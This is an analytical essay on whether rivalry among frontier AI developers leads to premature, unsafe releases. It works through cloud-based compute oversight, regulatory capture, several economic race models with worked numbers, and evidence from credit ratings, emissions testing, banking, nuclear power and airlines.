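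*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposes using cloud companies to help enforce rules on AI developers. A cloud company would secure its data centres, keep records of its largest customers, verify what they were doing, and cut off those that broke the rules. It already knows roughly how much compute a customer uses, and it can often tell large-scale training from the everyday running of a model without reading the customer's data. A law could therefore forbid it to host a very large training run until the developer had registered and shown its safety plan. The paper's example is a 2023 order by President Biden that had begun to require such customer records. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

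Concentrated chip ownership makes this practical. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a few cloud companies could enforce a rule against two of the three leading developers. But Google and Meta would be enforcing the rule against themselves. A cloud company would also lose a great deal of money by cutting off a big customer, and one that builds its own models might be too willing to cut off a competitor. A public authority would therefore have to decide whether to suspend service, and the cloud company would only carry out that decision.

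The United States already uses data centres in this way to control exports. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply such chips to China. If the allegations are true, an intermediary can help its customers evade a rule as well as enforce it. Cloud checks are also much weaker against people who run a finished open-weight model, because running a model takes far less compute than training it, so many of them can use their own machines.

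### Who writes the rules

A few rich companies are easier to inspect, but they also have the money to influence how they are inspected. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. In the Tom's Hardware article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". He notes that cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, now threaten the business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of American companies' calls for a slower pace suspicious for the same reason. Both accept that the companies also have genuine fears about safety.

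Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that established companies have large legal departments and can handle the cost of complying with dozens of different state laws, while a start-up with little money may give up. The article suggests that this is why people should be suspicious when Anthropic asks for regulation.

Developers reply that dangerous capabilities need rules no matter who has them. OpenAI backed California's auditing laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Amodei calls for compulsory tests for the same reason. Such rules would apply first to the companies with the most capable models, including these developers' own, and would not apply to a start-up with an ordinary model. This answers the complaint about cost better than the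 one about influence, because someone still has to define the dangerous capabilities, and the leading developers know the most about them.

The state laws look more like rules that established companies can accept than barriers to new competitors. Their most expensive duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue, and Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for most of the Illinois law. New York's legislators noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If the industry has captured regulation so far, it has probably done so by keeping the rules weak. Trout's mutual insurer would be more likely to exclude newcomers, since they would have to buy compulsory cover from a company owned by their competitors.

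Protecting small companies also creates a risk. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue that trains a very capable model must still publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but New York doesn't require it to have a safety framework or publish its assessments of catastrophic risk. It could put the weights online the day it finishes training. The unilateralist's curse implies that a rule won't do much good unless it binds the most optimistic developer, and that developer may be too small for the strictest parts of these laws to apply.

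## Whether rivalry makes firms release too early: the economic models

Economists have built mathematical models of when rivalry makes companies release too early. The results depend on the models' assumptions, and nobody has fitted the models to companies' actual release dates. They give fairly good reason to think that two rivals hurry more than a single owner would. The effect of adding a third or fourth rival is less clear, and whether companies become more careful as the danger grows depends on the model.

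### One race with one winner

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, and much of the later work builds on it. In its model, several teams compete to be the first to build an AI that would transform the economy. Each team's capability depends on its talent and money, and safety precautions slow the team down. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster, which in the 2016 version destroys all the value of the AI, according to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same set-up. The model also includes *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, to 1, where it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

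Suppose a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest score wins. If everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, then the leader chooses a safety level of

s = Δ / e

where e is the enmity and s can't exceed 1. If the leader took more care than this, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to win. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, that comes to 70%.

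More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of N teams is 1/(N + 1). At an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 98% with forty. A team with no rivals takes every precaution, which reduces the chance to zero, so in this model the second team adds more risk than all later teams combined.

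These numbers apply to an extreme race, in which the winner takes everything and each team chooses its safety level only once. AI companies have overtaken one another every few weeks and still found customers after falling behind. A company that expects another chance at the lead in two months has less reason to take safety risks to win it now.

### Dividing a fixed supply of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed supply of resources, such as compute. Each firm divides its share between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. When more firms split the supply, each spends a larger fraction of its share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

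They also find a critical number of firms. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI. Above it, firms expect to lose from AGI and race anyway. For example, suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rivals, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 100. If two equal firms race and the chance of catastrophe is 60%, each expects

0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −40

A firm that dropped out would expect a payoff of −60, because it would still suffer the catastrophe but could no longer win. Both firms therefore keep racing, although each would prefer that nobody built AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions to develop it.

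With these invented payoffs, each of N equal firms expects to gain from AGI only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1/(N + 1). This limit is 33% for two firms and 20% for four. Adding firms lowers the limit and raises the chance of catastrophe, so beyond some number of firms, every firm expects to lose from the race.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it makes AGI safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it. This is probably because firms care how soon AGI arrives. Firms that expect to gain from AGI hurry partly to get the gain sooner. If they have more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so this motive weakens and they can spend a larger fraction of them on safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI hold back a little because they want to delay it. More resources shorten the delay they can achieve, so this motive weakens too,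 and the wish to beat their rivals outweighs it.

A limit on compute could therefore backfire if only two or three firms are racing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. This is good advice only if the number of firms is below the critical number, which depends on how much firms value winning and fear a catastrophe, two things nobody can measure very well.

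The model's assumption of a fixed supply of chips roughly fits Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from Musk's company, in which the same chips passed from one developer to another. It fits less well when a new developer builds its own data centres, because that adds to the supply.

### Releasing before the tests are finished

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study release dates directly. In their model, a company has a new AI system that may be unsafe, and two periods in which to sell it. It can release the system at once, which shows for certain whether it is safe. Or it can spend the first period on tests, which never reject a safe system but catch only some unsafe ones. An unsafe system does harm in the period it is released. The company is liable for part of that harm and withdraws the system.

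If the company has no rival, it chooses the same release date as society would when

external harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit

Consumer surplus is what the system is worth to customers beyond what they pay for it. In this model, the company should bear the same share of the harm as it collects of the benefit. If it collects a quarter of the benefit, it should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it paid for only a tenth, it would release some systems too early. A law that makes developers pay for all the harm would lead them to hold back some systems that do more good than harm, unless they also collect all the benefit.

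Now suppose the company has a rival with a similar system. A safe system earns $100 million per period from the whole market, while an unsafe one creates $1 billion of liability. There is a 10% chance that both systems are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. One period of testing would show whether they are safe. A company that releases first and turns out to have a safe system keeps 70% of the market when its rival arrives. If both release at once, they share the profits and liability equally. The table gives one company's expected profit over the two periods, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas.

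| | Rival tests first | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | $45 million | $27 million |
| Company releases at once | $53 million | $40 million |

Each company does better by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested systems and expect $40 million each, although they would have expected $45 million each if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

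If the first company to release kept only 60% of the market, releasing at once would bring in $44 million against a rival that tested, while testing would bring in $45 million. Against a rival that released at once, releasing would bring in $40 million and testing $36 million. Each company would then do whatever it expected the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad outcome, in which both release at once, to the fear of missing out, and find that this fear makes premature release possible under a much wider range of conditions. If the first company kept 55%, both would test.

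They also find that similar technology makes a race more likely. If the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, a company with a safe system will probably face a competitor later, so it gains more by taking customers early. The effect is small in the example, where the gain from being first is $18 million when the systems share the same risk and about $16 million when their risks are independent. It is larger when unsafe systems are common.

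Similar technology can also make companies wait too long. When tests are poor, the best way to find out whether a system is safe is to watch a rival release a similar one. Suppose the chance that both systems are unsafe is 12%, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, and the first company keeps 55% of the market. If both companies released immediately, each would expect $28 million, compared with $22 million if both waited. But a company that waits while its rival releases expects $40 million, because the rival takes the risk and the waiting company learns the result. Both companies therefore wait, which reduces their profits but isn't necessarily bad for anyone else. Choi and colleagues show that if the harm to society is large enough, and the two periods matter about equally, society is best off when neither company releases before testing.

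How well this describes AI depends mostly on how many customers an early release wins permanently. Few businesses change their model provider in a given year, which suggests that early customers stay, but many can move work between the suppliers they already have. In the example, firms stop racing and test before release once the share of the market that an early release wins falls below a threshold somewhere between 55% and 70%. No one has measured the real share precisely enough to tell whether AI companies are above or below that threshold.

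The model also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system stops the harm, which is wrong once the weights are published. Yet one of Choi and colleagues' own proposals is public support for open-weight models. These would give customers cheap alternatives and so reduce the reward for being first, but nobody could withdraw an unsafe one.

### Two, three and four developers

Choi and colleagues compare two rivals with two companies that coordinate, so their model can't show the effect of adding a third rival. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varies the number of rivals. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable, with 5% going to safety research and the rest to serving customers.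 Slower progress leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability, but it also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. With the parameter values Gan uses, the benefit of the extra research is larger than the harm from the longer exposure.

A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. If there is none, one developer wins a prize, such as leadership of the market, and finishing earlier improves its odds. Each developer slows down only as long as another month of delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period. The reduction that a developer demands for one more month of delay is its hurdle:

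hurdle = Nr + k(N − 1)p

Here N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which is how much less a developer values money that arrives a month later. k measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With k at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize is a share p of the industry's total value, and under Gan's assumptions, p is 3/(3 + N).

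The formula follows from what a developer gains and loses by finishing a month sooner. It gains r from earlier income and k(N − 1)p/N from better odds. But it bears only one Nth of the hazard that its speed adds. Delay therefore has to remove N times as much hazard before it is worthwhile for the developer, and multiplying the gains by N gives the hurdle. For three developers,

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

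If a common rule sets the same speed for all developers, none can gain on a rival, and together they take all the hazard into account. The hurdle is then just r. Gan chooses the rule that maximises the developers' combined profits.

| | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
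| Two developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Merging three developers into two reduces the chance of catastrophe about as much as halving the advantage of a head start, which would lower it to 49%. But two developers still run almost nine times the risk they would under a common rule. With a single developer (N = 1), the formula gives a hurdle of 0.25%, the same as under the common rule. As in the 2016 model, going from one developer to two makes the most difference.

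The model's inputs are illustrative. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose k so that three racing developers would spend half of their compute on research. Gan assumed how fast developers race and worked out what would explain it, so the model isn't evidence that they race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of k fits the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, so many researchers would reject the 75% baseline.

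Developers race in this model both because they want the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard it creates. Without the contest for the prize, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%. If the contest stays but each developer counts all of its own hazard, the chance drops to 33%. Each factor strengthens the other's effect, so the share of the risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule. In the 25% scenario, the contest accounts for 44%, less than the uncounted hazard.

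Requiring more safety research has a limited benefit because developers respond by going faster. If every developer had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, racing developers would put the other 75% into capability research and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety.

If every developer published all its research findings immediately, there would be no race, because all of them would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would then change everyone's finishing date and everyone's hazard in the same proportion. A developer deciding whether to speed up would weigh the full hazard against the full gain in time, as a common rule does. Gan points out that real publication falls short of this, because companies publish late, keep some findings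 to themselves and can't keep the rest from foreign rivals. The catastrophe in the model is also a loss of control by the developers, so the model leaves out any harm from publication helping criminals, and its result offers little reassurance to someone who mainly fears misuse.

Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%, because they are still competing with each other. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of their business, a modest cut by one developer could even make the others speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly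 leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals usually slow down in Gan's model as well, so the practical disagreement is about how much they slow.

The case for having fewer developers also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan's baseline assumes that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, so four developers each create a quarter of it. This makes sense if all of them would make the same mistake. If instead each developer adds its own separate danger, the hurdle becomes

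3r + 3k(1 − 1/N)p

This gives 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. With five developers, each is as careful as with two, because its chance of winning is smaller and the prize makes up less of the industry's value. But five developers create two and a half times as much cumulative hazard as two. In Gan's calculations for one to five developers, total risk rises with the number under either assumption. Under the second, it rises because there are more developers that could cause harm, much as in the unilateralist's curse, and no longer because each one is more reckless.

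### Rivals that can watch each other

The developers in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep it. Real companies can change course when they see what a competitor is doing, and this can make restraint possible without a regulator. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate that they don't control. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap between that firm's capability and safety research widens.

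Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 30% a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 20%. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, which is half of full speed, their profits grow by 5%. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so if it also carries a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, both firms are better off at the slower pace.

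If one firm speeds up, its rival notices immediately and does the same, so the first firm takes on more risk without gaining a lead. This is why the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can restrain themselves, unlike firms in a one-off race.

Whether the firms race depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm with a clear lead would rather pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier, but no rate of progress completely rules out a race at intermediate risk, because the firms can still end up racing if both expect to.

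*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, competition can force firms to deploy AGI as fast as possible even when they expect to end up worse off, and even when the disaster could be existential, a situation the paper calls the "suicide region". The two models differ in how much the first firm to finish can win. In the 2025 paper, it gains a decisive advantage, so a rival that reacts afterwards is too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms advance in small steps and can respond to each step a rival takes. This fits today's market better, where a lead lasts weeks and the firm that loses it releases another AI model. If AI research became largely automatic and a few months' lead were enough to win permanently, the 2025 paper would be the better guide. That paper finds that well-designed liability could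 still deter an unsafe release.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes firms less willing to hold back. They consider firms whose internal systems become visible, and start to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. If both firms are supposed to work at half speed and one secretly works at full speed for six months, it gains a lead of three months' full-speed work before the other can respond. The longer the delay, the more tempting this is. AI companies do use models internally before announcing them, as Anthropic did for some weeks with Mythos Preview. New York and Illinois will require summaries of internal risks, but these go to officials, so they won't reassure rivals who can't see them.

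*Racing to the Precipice* warned that information can also make a race more dangerous. In its model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting a few precautions would be enough to win. The teams can't respond to each other once they have chosen. Openness should therefore help most when companies can still change their plans, and least shortly before a release that might decide the race.

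### People who fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested part of this with people. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it added to a player's own risk. Three versions of the game set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% and kept the rest of the competition the same.

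The state of the race explained more of the players' behaviour than their attitudes to risk did. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their first-round choices also predicted their later ones. The effect of being ahead or behind resembles Fudenberg and Koh's cautious equilibrium, where the firm that is behind races and the leader can pause. If executives react in the same way, a market in which the lead keeps changing hands will always contain an executive whose firm has just fallen behind and who feels pressed to catch up.

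The result is suggestive, but it has some weaknesses as evidence about companies. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses, which are more likely than planned tests to pick up coincidences. Unlike the players, executives have boards, lawyers and months to think. Every game had two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third would have made people more reckless. Players who chose unsafe play also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment tests how people respond to a rival, but not how much they care about harming others.

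### What a sole owner still ignores

In all of these models, whether or not a company has rivals, it slows down only because a disaster would hurt the company itself. Choi and colleagues' model can separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of ignoring harm to others. The table uses the earlier example with perfect tests, in which the company keeps 70% of the market by releasing first, and adds two assumptions: customers gain $300 million per period from a safe system, and an unsafe system does $10 billion of harm. It shows how high the chance of an unsafe system can be before each decision-maker prefers to test first.

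| Who decides | If liability is $1 billion | If liability is $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all harm and benefit | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| A sole owner, or two companies acting together | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| Two rivals, each releasing whatever the other does | 10.7% | 4.6% |
| Two rivals, each expecting the other to release | 12.3% | 5.3% |

If the chance is 6% and liability is $1 billion, a sole owner releases the system untested even though society would be better off if it waited. Merging the two rivals makes them somewhat more careful, but raising liability to $2.5 billion while they keep competing makes them much more careful. With both changes, the merged company makes the release decision that is best for society, because it bears a quarter of the harm and collects a quarter of the benefit.

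These numbers are invented, and some other choices would give rivalry a larger effect. For example, if the first company kept the whole market, the rivals' limits at $1 billion of liability would rise to 13.0% and 16.7%. In Gan's model, nearly all of the benefit comes from ending the race, because the catastrophe ruins the developers along with everybody else, so their own interest makes them move very slowly once nobody can overtake them. Concentration should therefore help most with disasters that would destroy the developer, such as losing control of a powerful system. It should help much less when the damage falls on other people, as when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital and the developer loses a few customers.

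A sole owner counts only what it could lose itself, even in the worst disasters. Gan's common rule also leaves out other people's losses, as well as customers' gains, because it maximises the developers' profits. The models leave out most of what rivals might do for safety, such as finding each other's mistakes or keeping a monopolist from abusing its power. Including those effects would make a sole owner look worse, but we can't tell from these models by how much.

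## What competition did to safety in other industries

Some other industries have come closer than AI to an experiment on the effects of competition. In these industries, a new competitor arrived or governments changed the rules for some firms before others, and researchers measured what happened to quality or safety. More competition made vehicle inspections more lenient and may have done the same to credit ratings. It seems to have made American banks riskier, but it did no measurable harm at American nuclear plants. None of these industries is much like AI, so understanding why the results differ is more useful than counting the cases on each side.

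### Customers who want a lenient inspector

A company that borrows by selling bonds pays a rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies' ratings rose as Fitch grew. The ratings also became less closely matched to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would fail to repay, which suggests that the rise did not simply reflect safer companies.

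A company pays for its own credit rating and wants a high one, while investors lose money if the rating is wrong. An agency still has a reason to be strict if a good reputation will bring it profitable business for years. An earlier draft of Becker and Milbourn's paper focused on whether a new competitor weakens that reason.

Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition may penalise high-quality ratings, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). He had an obvious interest in saying so, as does a leading AI developer that warns about its smaller rivals.

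However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. Overall, the evidence on how competition affects ratings is mixed.

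Vehicle inspections provide stronger evidence. New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to carry it out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 of these garages and other facilities carried out from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail, which harms everyone who breathes the exhaust. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and one driver's repairs can be worth over $2,000 a year to a garage.

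On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. At the low end, this means about 1 in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect of the first competitor was about three times as large. Similarly, in several economic models of AI racing, the second developer matters most. Pass rates kept rising until about the sixth competitor.

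Cars in crowded areas might simply be in better condition, but several comparisons count against this explanation:

- Competitors nearby made no difference at facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, and so have no customers to lose.
- The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose test is easier to cheat on, but hardly at all in newer ones.
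- It also disappeared for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

New garages reacted to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones did, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the decline in standards. But their estimates imply that newcomers started out stricter and passed more cars than established garages only when they had five or more competitors nearby, while the average garage had fewer than two.

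Competition explains only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of an older exhaust test in which 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. The comparison is rough, because that test was easier to cheat on and a garage with no competitor within two blocks may still have a competitor half a mile away. Still, it suggests that the main problem is letting garages inspect their own customers' cars, however many garages there are. Stricter standards don't necessarily solve this. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

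Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by installing devices that recognised when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models, based on real emissions data, that link stronger competition to more cheating.

### Banks with less to lose

A bank's *charter value* is what its right to stay in business is worth because of the profits it can expect in future. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley argued that competition makes banks take more risk by reducing this value. Suppose a bank can earn $10 million from safe loans. Risky loans would earn it $20 million with a 90% chance, but would otherwise make it fail and lose a charter worth V. Depositors or their insurer would bear the unpaid debts. In millions of dollars, the bank expects the risky loans to bring in

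0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × V

If V is 100, this comes to 8, and the bank prefers the safe loans. If competition reduces V to 56, it comes to 12.4, and the bank gambles.

In 2005 John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló made the opposite argument, based on what borrowers do. Suppose a business borrows $100 for either a safe project that returns $112 or a risky one that returns $118 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 4% interest, the safe project leaves the owner $8 and the risky one leaves $7 on average, because the owner defaults if it fails. If a bank with few competitors charges 9%, the safe project leaves $3 and the risky one $4.50 on average. Higher interest rates therefore encourage borrowers to gamble, which makes the bank's loans riskier even if the bank is cautious.

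Both arguments are sound but incomplete, so the question is which effect is larger. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) compared banks using differences in when American states began admitting out-of-state banks, between 1982 and 1995. When California admitted banks from Arizona, for example, southern California's banks faced more new competition than northern California's because they were closer to Arizona. The researchers could therefore compare banks in the same state and year, which rules out explanations such as a statewide recession.

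The sample covers 446 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1987 to 1995. When a company moved from fairly low to fairly high competition (from the 25th to the 75th percentile), its share price became about 48% more volatile and its charter value fell by about 44%. Its contribution to the risk of the wider banking system also rose. Keeley's argument predicts the fall in charter value. As competition rose, banks also lent more to new customers, whom they knew less well, and earned more of their income from activities other than lending.

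This is good evidence that sudden competition made existing banks riskier, though it shows more volatile shares, not more bank failures. Some earlier research points the other way. One study found that bad loans fell after states let in banks from other states, and another found more banking crises in countries that made it harder for new banks to enter. Jiang and colleagues consider such comparisons less reliable because states and countries differ in many other ways.

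When they replaced their measure of competition with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of bank concentration in each state, they found no clear relationship with risk. They also cite evidence that removing barriers to competition had made banking more concentrated. A market can therefore be both concentrated and fiercely competitive. Frontier AI seems to be such a market, with three developers taking the lead from one another every few weeks. A merger that raises the index would not necessarily reduce the pressure to release models quickly.

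Concentration also creates a problem that Keeley's argument omits. In 2008 the US government rescued several of its largest banks because their failure would have damaged the whole economy. If the bank in the example has a charter worth $100 million but expects a rescue half the time, its expected loss from failure drops from $10 million to $5 million. The risky loans are then worth $13 million, compared with $10 million for the safe ones, so the bank chooses the risky loans despite its valuable charter. A single AI developer that ran many of a country's hospitals and government offices might also expect a rescue.

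*Does more banking competition actually make our financial system safer* (2026), Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary of the research by Jiang and colleagues, recommends combining more competition with larger capital reserves, more transparency and closer supervision. Jiang and colleagues don't conclude that countries should keep competitors out.

### Nuclear plants that lose money when they stop

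Until the late 1990s, local utilities owned America's nuclear reactors, and regulators set prices that covered the utilities' costs. After many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some people feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. Safety appeared to improve at the sold reactors. Hausman's summary for the London School of Economics reports fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The improvement is more striking because the sold reactors were also producing more electricity.

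Hausman's explanation is that the new owners lose a lot of money when a reactor shuts down. Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so they earn large profits whenever they operate. At the wholesale prices of the time, about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor lost roughly $1.5 million in sales each day it was closed. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less to lose. If competition did improve safety here, it was because the maintenance that prevents accidents also keeps a plant earning money.

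*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) casts doubt on the improvement. After correcting problems with the data and methods in the earlier research, it finds a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper doesn't find that the sales made reactors less safe, so the original fear still looks wrong, at least for ordinary incidents.

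The sales also consolidated the industry, and Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, note that three companies came to control over a third of nuclear capacity. They link competition and consolidation together to a 10% gain in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter shutdowns. Companies that run many reactors may have learned more about how to run them well. In that case, the nuclear evidence supports both stronger competition for sales and more concentrated ownership of plants, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

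Hausman's explanation depends on a strong regulator, since part of what owners feared was closure by the regulator. She also warns that owners don't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, that nobody can measure the risk of one directly, and that owners may skip repairs at a plant close to permanent closure. More recently, *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) finds that relationships and incentives inside an agency can make nuclear oversight weaker and less consistent. A fall in enforcement actions in Hausman's results could therefore reflect more lenient inspectors, whereas emergency shutdowns are much harder to overlook.

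### Airlines with money to spare

If competition reduces profits, a company may have less to spend on safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested the link between profits and safety with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profits. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident record of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

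The relationship between profit and safety was stronger when Rose compared the same airline's good and bad years. This makes it less likely that it arose because some airlines had better managers, who were good at both safety and making money. The relationship was strongest among the smaller airlines and unclear among the largest. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines find it easier to raise money or face closer inspection.

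The overall effect is modest. Rose's main estimate implies that an airline would have about 3% more accidents if a new competitor reduced its margin by 3 percentage points. In *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (1987), Rose also found no decline in safety after the United States deregulated airline competition in 1978.

In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below target, according to Brigham Young University. He suspects that managers who are close to a target cut back on safety without fully intending to. If he is right, a secure monopolist would probably be careful, but so might a company that was losing badly. An AI developer just short of a revenue goal would be the most likely to cut back on safety.

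### Four conditions, applied to AI

The industries differ in who bears the harm, what buyers can see, how closely a regulator inspects, and how much a firm loses when something goes wrong.

| Industry | Effect of more competition | Who bears most of the harm | Can buyers judge safety or accuracy? | Does a regulator inspect? | What the firm loses after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Lower quality, disputed | Investors | The paying company prefers a high rating | Little before 2008 | Some reputation |
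| Emissions tests | More lenient | The public | Drivers prefer a pass | Yes, but cheating is hard to catch | Occasionally its licence |
| Banks | More risk, disputed | Depositors' insurer and the wider economy | Hardly | Yes | Its charter, unless rescued |
| Nuclear plants | No worse, perhaps safer | People nearby | No | Yes, and it can close a plant | Large profits every day |
| Airlines | No clear decline | Passengers and crew | Only crashes | Yes | Aircraft and customers |

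Five industries are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. But it is useful to compare emissions tests with nuclear plants. Most of the harm falls on outsiders in both, but a garage gains customers by being lenient, while a careless plant owner loses money.

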